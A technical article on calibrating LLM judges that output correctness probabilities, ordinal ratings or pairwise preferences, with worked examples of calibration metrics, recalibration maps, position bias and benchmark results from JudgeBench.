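# Calibrating LLM judges that give correctness probabilities, ordinal scores or pairwise preferences

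## How LLM judges answer, and what it means for a judge to be calibrated

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates answers, usually those of other language models. It takes a question, one or two candidate answers and an instruction, and returns a verdict, which can be a number, a grade or a choice. Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so LLM judges spread quickly once they seemed to work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with human votes on chatbot answers. The two agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

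Benchmarks now use LLM judges wherever no program can check an answer, and developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards when training models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers two ways of computing the reward. In the first, the judge scores each answer by itself. In the second, it compares the answer with others written for the same prompt, and the reward is the share of comparisons won. Training took roughly six times as long the second way. A system can also use a judge's confidence to sort cases, keeping the high-confidence verdicts and passing the rest to a stronger model or a person, as Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues point out in *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025).

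Sorting judgments by confidence depends most on the confidence values being accurate. A leaderboard can still rank models correctly if the judge's errors fall evenly on all of them. But suppose a rule accepts every judgment with confidence above 0.9 and sends the rest to a person. If those accepted judgments are right only about 70% of the time, the rule lets through far more errors than intended.

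### One question, three formats

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) uses the question "Which is larger, 3.8 or 3.11?" to illustrate its tests of judges. Suppose one candidate answer is "3.8, because 0.8 is greater than 0.11" and the other is "3.11".

A judge that returns a *correctness probability* sees one answer at a time. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for only a number between 0.0 and 1.0, so the entire output might be `0.97` for the first answer and `0.04` for the second. The two numbers need not add up to one, since both answers can be right or both can be wrong. The prompt asks how correct the answer is, but the study treats the reply as the probability that the answer is correct, which is different when an answer is half right.

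An *ordinal score* also applies to one answer at a time. Zheng and colleagues prompt the judge for a short explanation and then a grade from 1 to 10, which gives `Rating: 9` for the first answer and perhaps `Rating: 2` for the second. (The real output puts the number in double square brackets so that a script can find it.) The grades have an order, but the step from 2 to 3 may not be the same size as the step from 8 to 9.

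For a *pairwise preference*, the judge reads both answers in one prompt, labeled A and B, and ends its explanation with `A`, `B`, or `C` for a tie. Here it should end with `A`. That letter doesn't show how good either answer is. If both answers had been correct, the judge could still have preferred the clearer one.

Researchers mix these formats freely. Radharapu and colleagues had some judges score each answer in a pair from 0 to 10, and treated the higher-scoring answer as the judge's preference. Other judges chose among five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better".

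### Where a confidence number comes from

The letter `A` alone doesn't show the judge's confidence in its verdict. The simplest remedy is to prompt the model to write a probability as text, which is called *verbalized confidence*. The prompts of Radharapu and colleagues, for example, request a number from 0 to 100 for how likely the verdict is to be right. This works with any model, but the numbers can be coarse. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. Nearly all the probabilities from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Confidence in a verdict must also be converted to get the probability that the judged answer is correct. If a judge rejects an answer with 95% confidence, that probability is 0.05.

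A second source is the *token probability* of the verdict. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (word or symbol) that could come next. If `A` gets 0.72 and `B` gets 0.18, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, dividing by their sum gives A a probability of 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.8. Many commercial services don't provide these values, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues note. When a judge reasons in writing first, the reasoning has often settled the verdict before the judge states it, and the token probability then reflects little of the doubt about the reasoning itself. Typed decision models, a class of products new in 2026, skip the text and return a probability for each allowed option in a single pass. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them as judges.

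Finally, one can run the judge several times with some randomness switched on and use the share of runs that return a verdict as its probability, so eight `A`s in ten runs give 0.8. Radharapu and colleagues settled on ten runs, which costs roughly ten times as much as one. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two older OpenAI models 50 times on each of 29 questions, and on average 13.6% of the runs departed from the majority verdict. On one question 56% did, which is possible only because a tie counted as a third outcome. With randomness off, there is little variation to measure, though *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that one judge still changed about 2.9% of its verdicts between identical runs.

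Agreement among runs measures whether a judge is repeatable, not whether it is correct. A judge that makes the same mistake in all ten runs gets a confidence of 1.0 by this measure. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but still heavily favored answers in one position.

These sources can give different numbers for the same case, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model may be well calibrated by one source and badly calibrated by another. The source doesn't change what the number should match, because every report of an event's probability has the same target when the available information is the same (*Probability Contracts*, 2026).

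### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A judge is calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct, and the same match holds at every other value it uses. Formally, P(correct | stated probability = s) = s for every s. "Correct" here means correct according to a reference label, the outcome against which researchers check the judge, such as the result of a unit test on a piece of code. Calibration also depends on the mix of cases, so a judge may be calibrated on school arithmetic but not on program code.

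Ten invented judgments are enough to show how the usual measures work.

| Answer | Stated probability | Reference label (1 = correct) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

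*Expected calibration error* (ECE) compares stated and observed frequencies group by group. Of the five answers at 0.9, four are correct, a gap of 0.1. Of the four at 0.7, half are correct, a gap of 0.2. The single answer at 0.2 is wrong, again a gap of 0.2. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the cases gives

ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.15.

Real judges give many different probabilities, so researchers group them into bins, often ten of equal width, and the measured calibration depends on the choice of bins. Small samples can also show gaps by chance. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives five answers a probability of 0.9 each, at least one will be wrong about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), so one wrong answer in five doesn't show that the judge is miscalibrated.

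The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the label y. The last column adds up to 2.05, so the score is 0.205; lower is better. *Log loss* is the mean of −ln p for correct answers and −ln(1 − p) for incorrect ones, here 0.607. It punishes confident mistakes much harder, and a single 1.0 on a wrong answer makes it infinite. Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a judge does best on average by stating the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line. If an answer is correct with probability q and the judge states p, the expected penalty is

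q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is out of the judge's hands, and the first vanishes only at p = q.

*AUROC* depends only on the order of the stated probabilities. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Six correct and four incorrect answers make 24 pairs. The correct answer has the higher probability in 14 pairs, the lower in 2 and the same in 8, so AUROC is (14 + 4) / 24 = 0.75. Halving every stated probability would ruin the calibration but leave AUROC at 0.75.

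Accuracy is an even coarser measure. If the judge passes everything it scores above 0.5, seven of its ten verdicts are right, and lowering every 0.9 to 0.51 would not change any of them.

A second judge might give all ten answers a probability of 0.6. Six of them are correct, so this judge is perfectly calibrated. But its scores are useless for choosing which answers to review, because they are all the same.

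| Judge | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the ten judgments | 0.15 | 0.205 | 0.607 | 0.75 |
| Always 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 replaced by 0.8, 0.5 and 0 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.527 | 0.75 |

The constant judge scores best on ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense caution that a model can push ECE towards zero just by stating its overall accuracy. Proper scoring rules avoid this problem because they reward separating good answers from bad ones as well as calibrated probabilities. A constant forecast at the base rate π has a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is a useful baseline. In the four-option test of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, blind guessing with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Those models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but the baseline is calculated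 the same way for judges.

### Three maps from raw to corrected probabilities

The last row of the table comes from a *calibration map*, a function that corrects raw outputs without changing the model. One fits the map on a calibration set, which contains judgments with their reference labels, and then applies it to new cases. Two common maps work on log-odds, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)). The inverse function, σ, turns log-odds back into a probability.

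*Temperature scaling*, g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T), has one parameter, T > 0. A T above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 0.5. With T = 2, a stated 0.9 becomes 0.75 (odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1), 0.7 becomes 0.60 and 0.2 becomes 0.33. Temperature scaling can correct general overconfidence or underconfidence, but it leaves 0.5 unchanged and cannot move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other.

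*Platt scaling* adds a shift b, giving g(s) = σ(a · logit(s) + b), so it can also correct a judge that is consistently too lenient or too harsh. With a = 1 and b = −ln 3, the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 become 0.75, 0.44 and 0.08. The shift is a second parameter to estimate. If the fit drives a to zero, the map returns the same number for every answer, which makes the judge useless for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

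*Isotonic regression* fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. It assumes no particular formula, so it can change the scale in any way that doesn't reverse the order. The usual algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, starts from the share of correct answers at each raw value and merges neighbouring values whenever the higher one has a lower share. In the ten judgments, the shares already rise from 0 to 0.5 to 0.8, so the fitted function leaves them unchanged. This flexibility is risky with little data. The corrected value of 0 is based on one answer, and if a later answer with a raw value of 0.2 were correct, the log loss would be infinite.

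None of these recalibration methods can distinguish between two answers with the same raw score. Temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores, as does Platt scaling with a positive slope a, so neither changes AUROC. Isotonic regression can change AUROC, but only by merging different scores into ties.

### Position bias and ties

Pairwise judging, unlike judging single answers, is open to *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in only 24%.

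Norman and colleagues measure position bias in two ways. Net lean is the distance between 0.5 and the first position's share of wins when the judge sees every pair in both orders. The position flip rate is the fraction of pairs on which swapping the order changes the verdict. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first on some pairs, and whichever comes second on equally many, has no net lean but is still unreliable on all of those pairs.

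Newer judges are generally less biased by position. In the comparison by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the order changed at most 6 verdicts in 100, beyond those that change by chance, for five LLM judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones. However, all eight typed decision models were biased by position. A model's bias can also vary with the kind of text it judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 comparisons of text summaries, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. Norman and colleagues, who measured net leans from 0.002 to 0.192 across 21 judges, found a lean of only 0.041 for the same model on chatbot answers. The two measures differ, but low bias on one kind of text is a poor guide to bias on another.

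If the judge returns probabilities, the effect of answer order is easy to remove by judging each pair in both orders and averaging, though this takes twice as many judge calls. For example, if answer A gets 0.9 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, its average is 0.75. Averaging doesn't guarantee that the result is calibrated, which would mean that answers with an average of 0.75 win 75% of such comparisons.

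When a judge returns only a letter, there are no probabilities to average across the two orders. Zheng and colleagues declared a winner only if the same answer won in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this rule on pairs that had one clearly better answer but were designed to mislead judges. It found that the rule lowered agreement with the human labels by 3 to 13 percentage points because it discarded correct verdicts. The rule also makes ties ambiguous, since the judge may have rated the two answers equally good or picked a different one in each order. A stated probability of 0.5 has the same ambiguity.

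### Do ratings and preferences need targets of their own?

ECE, the Brier score and the three maps all assume that an answer is either correct or incorrect, so a stated probability of 0.9 can be compared with how often such answers are correct. It is less clear what `Rating: 9` should match when two human graders would give a 7 and a 10, or what `A` should match when people disagree about which answer they prefer. Afrin and Shihab, whose theory covers only binary correctness, say as a limitation that ordinal scores and pairwise preferences "require separate calibration targets", but they don't argue for this.

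It isn't clear that correctness probabilities, ordinal scores and pairwise preferences each need their own calibration target. A score can be turned into a yes-or-no event, such as whether a human grader would give the answer at least an 8. So can a preference, such as whether the next person would choose A. The same formulas then apply unchanged. Even if the targets do differ, the formats might not need separate correction methods, since Platt scaling works on any event with a stated probability.

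## Mathematical analysis: what has to be predicted in each format

Platt scaling can run on all three formats, but what the corrected number means depends on the labels used to fit it. A map fitted to unit-test results gives the probability that an answer passes the tests, while one fitted to human choices gives the probability that an answer wins a comparison.

### The three targets

For a correctness probability, Afrin and Shihab use the target P(correct | s), where s is the judge's stated probability.

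For an ordinal score, the label is the rating R that a human grader gives, a whole number from 1 to K. The target is the distribution P(R = k | judge's output) over the ratings k = 1 to K. Suppose that when a judge returns `4` on a five-point scale, human graders give a 5 in 50% of cases, a 4 in 30% and a 3 in 20%. The target for a `4` from this judge is that whole distribution, which a single number cannot represent. Some judges return a probability for every rating instead of one score. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) calls such a forecast auto-calibrated if the outcomes follow the stated distribution whenever the forecaster states it.

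For a pairwise preference, *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the target as the probability that a person drawn at random from a chosen population prefers answer B to answer A. This is the preference share, and a single recorded choice is one draw from that population. Doctors and patients may split differently over the same two pieces of medical advice, so a judge calibrated for one group can be badly miscalibrated for the other.

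### Confidence in an answer and confidence in a verdict

When a pairwise judge returns `A` with 80% confidence, the 80% is the probability that the reference label also favours A. It is not the probability that A is correct, since A may be the better of two wrong answers.

Checking only whether a judge's confidence in its verdicts is calibrated can also miss large errors. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give the example of a classifier that always states a confidence of 0.6. Half the time it predicts class 1 and is right in 20% of those cases, and half the time it predicts class 2 and is always right. Its overall accuracy is 0.6, so its ECE is zero. A pairwise judge that behaved like this would report 60% confidence in every verdict, even though it was usually wrong when it chose `A` and always right when it chose `B`. Position bias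 can produce a milder version, because a judge that picks the first answer too readily is right less often when it picks the first answer than when it picks the second.

The effect also occurs in practice. Gupta and Ramdas examined an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten classes of small pictures. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the average confidence of 0.545 nearly matched accuracy. But accuracy was about 0.2 when the classifier predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another.

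For pairwise judges, an easy remedy is to convert every verdict into a probability that A wins before measuring calibration. A verdict of `B` at 60% confidence becomes a probability of 0.4 for A. In the example, A then wins 20% of the cases at 0.6 and none at 0.4, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.4.

### Majority labels and preference shares

If 6 of 10 people prefer B, the observed preference share is 0.6 and the majority label is B. The probability the judge should state depends on which of these the researcher uses as the reference. If the label is the choice of one of the ten people, picked at random, stating 0.6 for B has an expected Brier penalty of 0.24, and stating 1.0 has an expected penalty of 0.40. If the label is the majority choice, the penalties are 0.16 and 0, respectively.

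Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, computed ECE on a dataset in which 100 people had labelled each pair of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their ideal forecaster states the exact share of people who chose each label. Its top choice always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is much lower because people disagree, and its ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, scored better, with an ECE of 0.14 before temperature scaling and 0.03 after.

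Baan and colleagues also measured the distance between each stated distribution and the human one, defined as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Temperature scaling reduced the average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. The dataset's creators had picked sentence pairs on which people were likely to disagree, so the conflict would be smaller on most tasks. Where people nearly always agree, predicting the majority label is almost the same as predicting the share of people who chose each label.

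Majority labels from small groups are also noisy. If the true share for B is 0.6 and ten people vote, B wins a majority only 63% of the time, A wins 17% of the time, and they tie 20% of the time.

One recorded choice per pair is enough to train or fit a judge to predict preference shares. Li and colleagues prove this for the Brier score and for log loss with a small clipping of extreme values. For the Brier score, the expected penalty for each pair is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is now the preference share. This is lowest at p = q, even though the judge is never given q.

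With only one person's choice per pair, researchers can't tell whether an individual prediction is right. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer B on half of the pairs and 30% prefer it on the other half. A judge that states a probability of 0.6 for B on every pair is calibrated but wrong about each one. Researchers need several people's choices on the same pair to see these errors directly. Ratings have the same problem. If 50% of the human grades for answers the judge scored `4` are 5s, each answer might get a 5 from half of its graders, or half of the answers might get a 5 from all of their graders.

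### Correctness does not determine preference

Suppose answer A is correct with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.6. If only correctness counts, how often A beats B depends not just on these probabilities but also on how often both answers are correct.

Let j be the probability that both are correct. Then only A is correct with probability 0.8 − j, and only B with probability 0.6 − j. If a comparison is decisive only when exactly one answer is correct, A's share of the decisive comparisons is

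(0.8 − j) / (1.4 − 2j).

The two probabilities add up to 1.4, so the answers must both be correct at least 40% of the time. They can't both be correct more than 60% of the time.

| How the answers' errors are related | Both correct (j) | Decisive comparisons | A's share of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never both wrong | 0.40 | 60% | 0.67 |
| Independent | 0.48 | 44% | 0.73 |
| B correct only when A is | 0.60 | 20% | 1.00 |

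So A's share can be anywhere between 2/3 and 1 even when both correctness probabilities are perfectly calibrated. In practice, people also choose between two correct answers based on clarity or tone, which correctness probabilities don't measure.

### Preference does not determine quality

The *Bradley–Terry model* is the standard way to turn comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a score θ and sets

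P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B).

The independent case in the table has exactly this form, with the log-odds of being correct as the scores. The odds are 4 to 1 for A and 1.5 to 1 for B, which gives 4 / (4 + 1.5), or about 0.73.

Only the difference between the scores matters in this model. Adding 10 to every θ leaves every preference unchanged, so no number of comparisons can show whether the answers are good. Two answers with correctness probabilities of about 0.12 and 0.05 have the same difference in log-odds as two with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, so A's share is again 0.73. Fixing the absolute level requires another kind of label, such as unit-test results for at least some of the answers.

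The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that preferences are consistent with a single ranking. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a share of 2/3. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these shares. The preference share as Li and colleagues define it does not depend on the model, so it is still defined for these answers.

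### An average rating does not determine either

If ten graders all give an answer a 3, its mean rating is 3. If five graders give a second answer a 1 and five give it a 5, its mean is also 3, but half of the graders rate it at least a 4, while none rated the first answer that high. A judge that predicts the mean perfectly can't distinguish between the two answers.

The answer with the higher mean rating can be the one that fewer people prefer. Suppose everyone rates answer X at 3, while 60% of people rate answer Y at 4 and the rest rate it at 1. X has the higher mean, 3 against 2.8, but if people prefer whichever answer they rate higher, 60% prefer Y.

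Taking a mean also treats all steps on the scale as equal. If the step from 4 to 5 counts double, so that a 5 is worth 6 points, the answer with the split ratings averages 3.5 and scores higher than the one with ten 3s. The probability of a rating of at least 4 doesn't depend on how many points each rating is worth.

### What an increasing map leaves unchanged

Once there is a target with labels, the raw output can be corrected. Afrin and Shihab prove that correcting it with a strictly increasing map g never changes AUROC. AUROC depends only on how often the score S⁺ of a randomly drawn correct answer exceeds the score S⁻ of a randomly drawn incorrect one, and on how often the two tie. Because g is strictly increasing, g(S⁺) > g(S⁻) exactly when S⁺ > S⁻, and the corrected scores tie exactly when the raw scores do.

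The argument also holds for labels that aren't binary. Rank correlations between a judge's ratings and human ratings depend only on order, so a strictly increasing map leaves them unchanged. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) compared several corrections for ordinal scores and found a median Spearman rank correlation with human ratings of 0.494 both before and after correction, even with methods that could reorder the answers.

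A developer who uses a judge to pick the best of several answers to a question therefore gains nothing from a strictly increasing correction, because the same answer still scores highest. Fitting a separate map for each kind of question can, however, change how answers to different kinds of question rank against each other. If a raw 0.8 on program code becomes 0.5 and a raw 0.7 on arithmetic stays at 0.7, the arithmetic answer now ranks higher, even though each map is increasing.

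### When a judge is off by one

Ordinal judges can be consistently one step too harsh or too lenient, an error that has no real counterpart when answers are only correct or incorrect. *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) shows that a common kind of correction can't repair this.

Let q(k) be the judge's probability for rating k, and let π(k) be the overall frequency of that rating among the human labels, known as the label prior. The correction trusts the judge to a degree β, between 0 and 1, and otherwise falls back on the prior:

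p̂(k) = β q(k) + (1 − β) π(k).

Subtracting π(k) from both sides gives

p̂(k) − π(k) = β (q(k) − π(k)).

The correction therefore shrinks every gap between the judge and the prior by the same factor. If the judge gives a rating less probability than the prior does, no choice of β can raise that rating's probability above its prior probability. Wang and colleagues call this scalar rigidity.

Suppose a judge assigns probability 1 to a 4 whenever people would give a 5, and 30% of all human ratings are 5s. Since q(5) = 0, the corrected probability of a 5 is (1 − β) × 0.3. It is highest at β = 0, where it equals 0.3 and the judge is ignored altogether. Yet this judge is extremely informative, because anyone who knew the pattern could read each 4 as a 5. The example is extreme, but near-certainty is common. On the reviews and transcripts that Wang and colleagues used, the models' most probable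 rating had an average probability of 0.92 to 0.96.

The same formula applies to correctness, which has only two outcomes. In that case, a fully confident judge fails only if its verdict is evidence for the opposite outcome, for example if answers it calls correct are wrong more often than answers in general. Such a judge is misleading unless a correction reverses its verdicts. With five ratings, judges that are nearly right also fail.

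Temperature scaling has a similar limit. It raises each probability in the distribution to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. This can move some probability to the neighbouring rating, but the most probable rating never changes. Correcting an off-by-one error requires a map that can move probability along the scale, such as the five-parameter one in *CORDIAL*. A full table of conversion probabilities from judge ratings to human ratings can also correct it, but for five ratings it has 20 free parameters.

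### Swapping the two answers

Pairwise preferences have to satisfy a condition that correctness probabilities don't. If ties are impossible,

P(A beats B) = 1 − P(B beats A).

A judge with position bias gives different probabilities for the same pair when A and B swap places. Li and colleagues measure this by running the judge in both orders, adding its probability for B in one order to its probability for A in the other, and subtracting 1. The result is zero if order has no effect.

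Averaging over both orders, as Badshah, Emami and Sajjad do in *SCOPE* (2026), restores the condition, but a later calibration map can break it again. To preserve the condition, a map g needs g(1 − p) = 1 − g(p) for every p. In Platt scaling, swapping the answers turns logit(p) into −logit(p), so the two corrected probabilities are

σ(a · logit(p) + b) and σ(−a · logit(p) + b).

Because 1 − σ(u) = σ(−u), the corrected probabilities for A over B and B over A add up to 1 only if the intercept b is 0. With a raw probability of 0.5 and b = 0.4, the corrected probability is σ(0.4) = 0.599 in both directions, which is impossible because the two add up to more than 1. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so its corrected probabilities always add up to 1.

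Such an intercept can easily arise by accident. If answer A comes from the stronger model in most of the calibration pairs, the fitted intercept will favor A, even though the letter is uninformative on new pairs. Adding a copy of every calibration pair with the answers swapped and the label flipped makes the best-fitting intercept zero.

An intercept can, however, correct position bias before the two orders are averaged. Suppose a judge adds 0.4 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first, and the true preference share for A is 0.8. The judge gives A a probability of 0.856 when A comes first and 0.728 when it comes second. Platt scaling of the first answer's probability, with a = 1 and b = −0.4, recovers 0.8 in both orders. Averaging the two raw probabilities instead gives 0.792.

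A single intercept can correct the position bias because the bias is constant. If a judge favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others, no single intercept can correct both, but averaging over the two answer orders still gives consistent probabilities.

### Can everything be reduced to yes-or-no events?

Ratings and preferences can be turned into yes-or-no events, to which the usual formulas apply, and this is the serious objection to treating the formats separately. Gupta and Ramdas formalize this idea for classification with several classes. They show that many popular definitions of calibration amount to a set of yes-or-no checks, and that methods for binary outcomes can satisfy each check.

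Platt scaling is enough for many uses, such as predicting whether a grader would give an answer at least a 4. But it still needs labels for that event. Even a thousand unit-test results or pairwise choices don't show how often people give at least a 4. The same formula can be used for all three formats, but a map fitted to one kind of label can't simply be reused for another.

The reduction can also cause problems when someone needs the whole distribution of ratings, because thresholds fitted separately can give contradictory predictions. On a five-point scale, the four thresholds are at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, and 5. *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation* (Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka, 2019) describes the same problem in estimating age from photographs, where one yes-or-no predictor may put a person above 30 while another puts the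 same person below 20.

With Platt scaling, contradictions come from unequal slopes. Let x be the log-odds of the judge's raw score, and suppose the separate fits are

P(R ≥ 3) = σ(x + 0.5) and P(R ≥ 4) = σ(2x − 0.5).

At x = 2, the predicted probability is 0.924 for a rating of at least 3 and 0.971 for a rating of at least 4, so the probability of exactly 3 would be −0.047. Cao and colleagues avoid this by giving all thresholds the same slope and letting only the intercepts differ. The curves are then shifted copies of each other and never cross, and the fitted intercepts come out in the right order.

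Another solution is to predict each step conditionally, as *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (2021) does. The first predictor estimates the probability of at least a 2, the second the probability of at least a 3 given at least a 2, and so on. If the first three predictions are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, multiplying them cumulatively gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.63 and 0.315 for scores of at least 2, 3 and 4. Since no factor exceeds 1, the probabilities can't rise from one threshold to the next. Both methods still use yes-or-no predictions, but unlike ordinary Platt scaling, they link those predictions to each other.

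Even consistent thresholds aren't always enough. Gneiting and Resin construct a forecast with three ordered outcomes, here labelled poor, fair and good. The forecaster states each of three distributions equally often.

| Stated: poor, fair, good | Actual: poor, fair, good |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 |

All three rows are wrong, but every yes-or-no check passes. For "poor", the two rows that state 0.25 have actual frequencies of 0.1 and 0.4, which average 0.25. For "poor or fair", the two rows that state 0.75 have actual frequencies of 0.9 and 0.6, which average 0.75. The checks for "fair" and "good" pass for the same reason. Correcting each of these events separately would change nothing, because the errors are visible only when all three probabilities are considered together.

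This can't happen with a correctness probability. When there are only two outcomes, one number gives the whole distribution, so calibrating that number calibrates everything. The same is true of a forced choice between A and B, so the main mathematical difference is between formats with two outcomes and formats with more than two. Gupta and Ramdas note that checking a whole distribution directly becomes infeasible with as few as four or five classes, since it means conditioning on the entire list of probabilities.

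### The ranked probability score

The Brier score extends to several outcomes by adding up the squared errors for each one, but it ignores the order of the outcomes. Suppose a human grader gives a 5. One judge put probability 0.4 on 5 and 0.6 on 4, and another put 0.4 on 5 and 0.6 on 1. Both have a Brier score of 0.72 and the same log loss, although the first judge was much closer.

The *ranked probability score* (RPS) takes order into account by using cumulative probabilities. Let F_k be the judge's probability of a rating of k or lower. If the human rating is y, then

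RPS = Σ (F_k − 1{y ≤ k})², summed over k = 1 to K − 1,

where 1{y ≤ k} is 1 if the human rating is k or lower and 0 otherwise. The first judge's cumulative probabilities are 0, 0, 0 and 0.6, so its RPS is 0.6² = 0.36. The second judge's are 0.6 at all four thresholds, so its RPS is 4 × 0.36 = 1.44. Lower is better, and with only two outcomes the RPS is the ordinary Brier score for a binary event.

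The RPS is proper because each term is a Brier score for one threshold. The expected value of each term is lowest when F_k is the true cumulative probability, and together those probabilities determine the whole distribution. The RPS also penalizes the errors in the three-outcome example, where the stated distributions have an expected score of 0.417, against 0.387 for the actual ones.

Pairwise judges that allow ties can also use the ranked probability score (RPS). *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi et al., 2025) orders the outcomes as "B is better", "tie" and "A is better", and uses the RPS to fit a model of preferences with ties. With this order, the RPS penalizes mistaking a win for a tie less than mistaking it for a loss. It gives every threshold equal weight, so if the only decision is whether to accept answers that people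 would rate at least 4, the Brier score for that event is the better measure.

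## Benchmark measurements: does a judge's confidence match its accuracy?

Most measurements of LLM judges use test cases with one accepted verdict and check the judge's confidence in its own verdict, even when the judge compares two answers. A judge that can only guess when forced to choose between two answers should therefore state a confidence of 0.5.

### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

Tian, Han and colleagues (*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. One answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle error. They compared verbalized confidence, agreement among ten runs and, for eight of the models, the token probability of the verdict. The table gives the ECE for eight of the 14 models, along with their accuracy in the verbalized-confidence runs.

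| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, verbalized | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 0.12 | 0.13 | – |
| o3-mini | 74% | 0.16 | 0.18 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

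The errors are mostly overconfidence, and they grow as accuracy falls, because the weaker judges are about as confident as the stronger ones. Verbalized confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among runs for nine of the 14 models, and a lower ECE than token probability for six of the eight.

Agreement among runs did badly because many judges tend to give the same verdict each time. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 64.3% of the pairs, so its ECE would have been 0.357 if all ten runs had agreed on every pair. The measured ECE was 0.345. Token probabilities can be just as uninformative. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that they exceed 0.999 when the judge has to reply in a structured data format. On three Qwen3.5 models, they tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

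Tian and colleagues also computed the Brier score, log loss and two variants of ECE, one with equally filled bins and one that reports only the worst bin's error. The Brier scores can be compared with what each judge would get if it always gave its overall accuracy as its confidence. GPT-4o's verbalized confidence scored 0.40, worse than the 0.25 it would get with that constant. Of the 14 models, only DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B scored better with their verbalized confidence than with the constant.

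### Why the errors on JudgeBench are so large

An accuracy of 20% is well below the 50% that guessing between two answers would give, probably because of the benchmark's scoring rule. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) shows each pair in both orders and counts a judge as wrong if it contradicts itself. Tian and colleagues don't state their rule, but one of their accuracies for GPT-4o, 50.86%, exactly matches the figure Tan and colleagues report for a plain GPT-4o judge.

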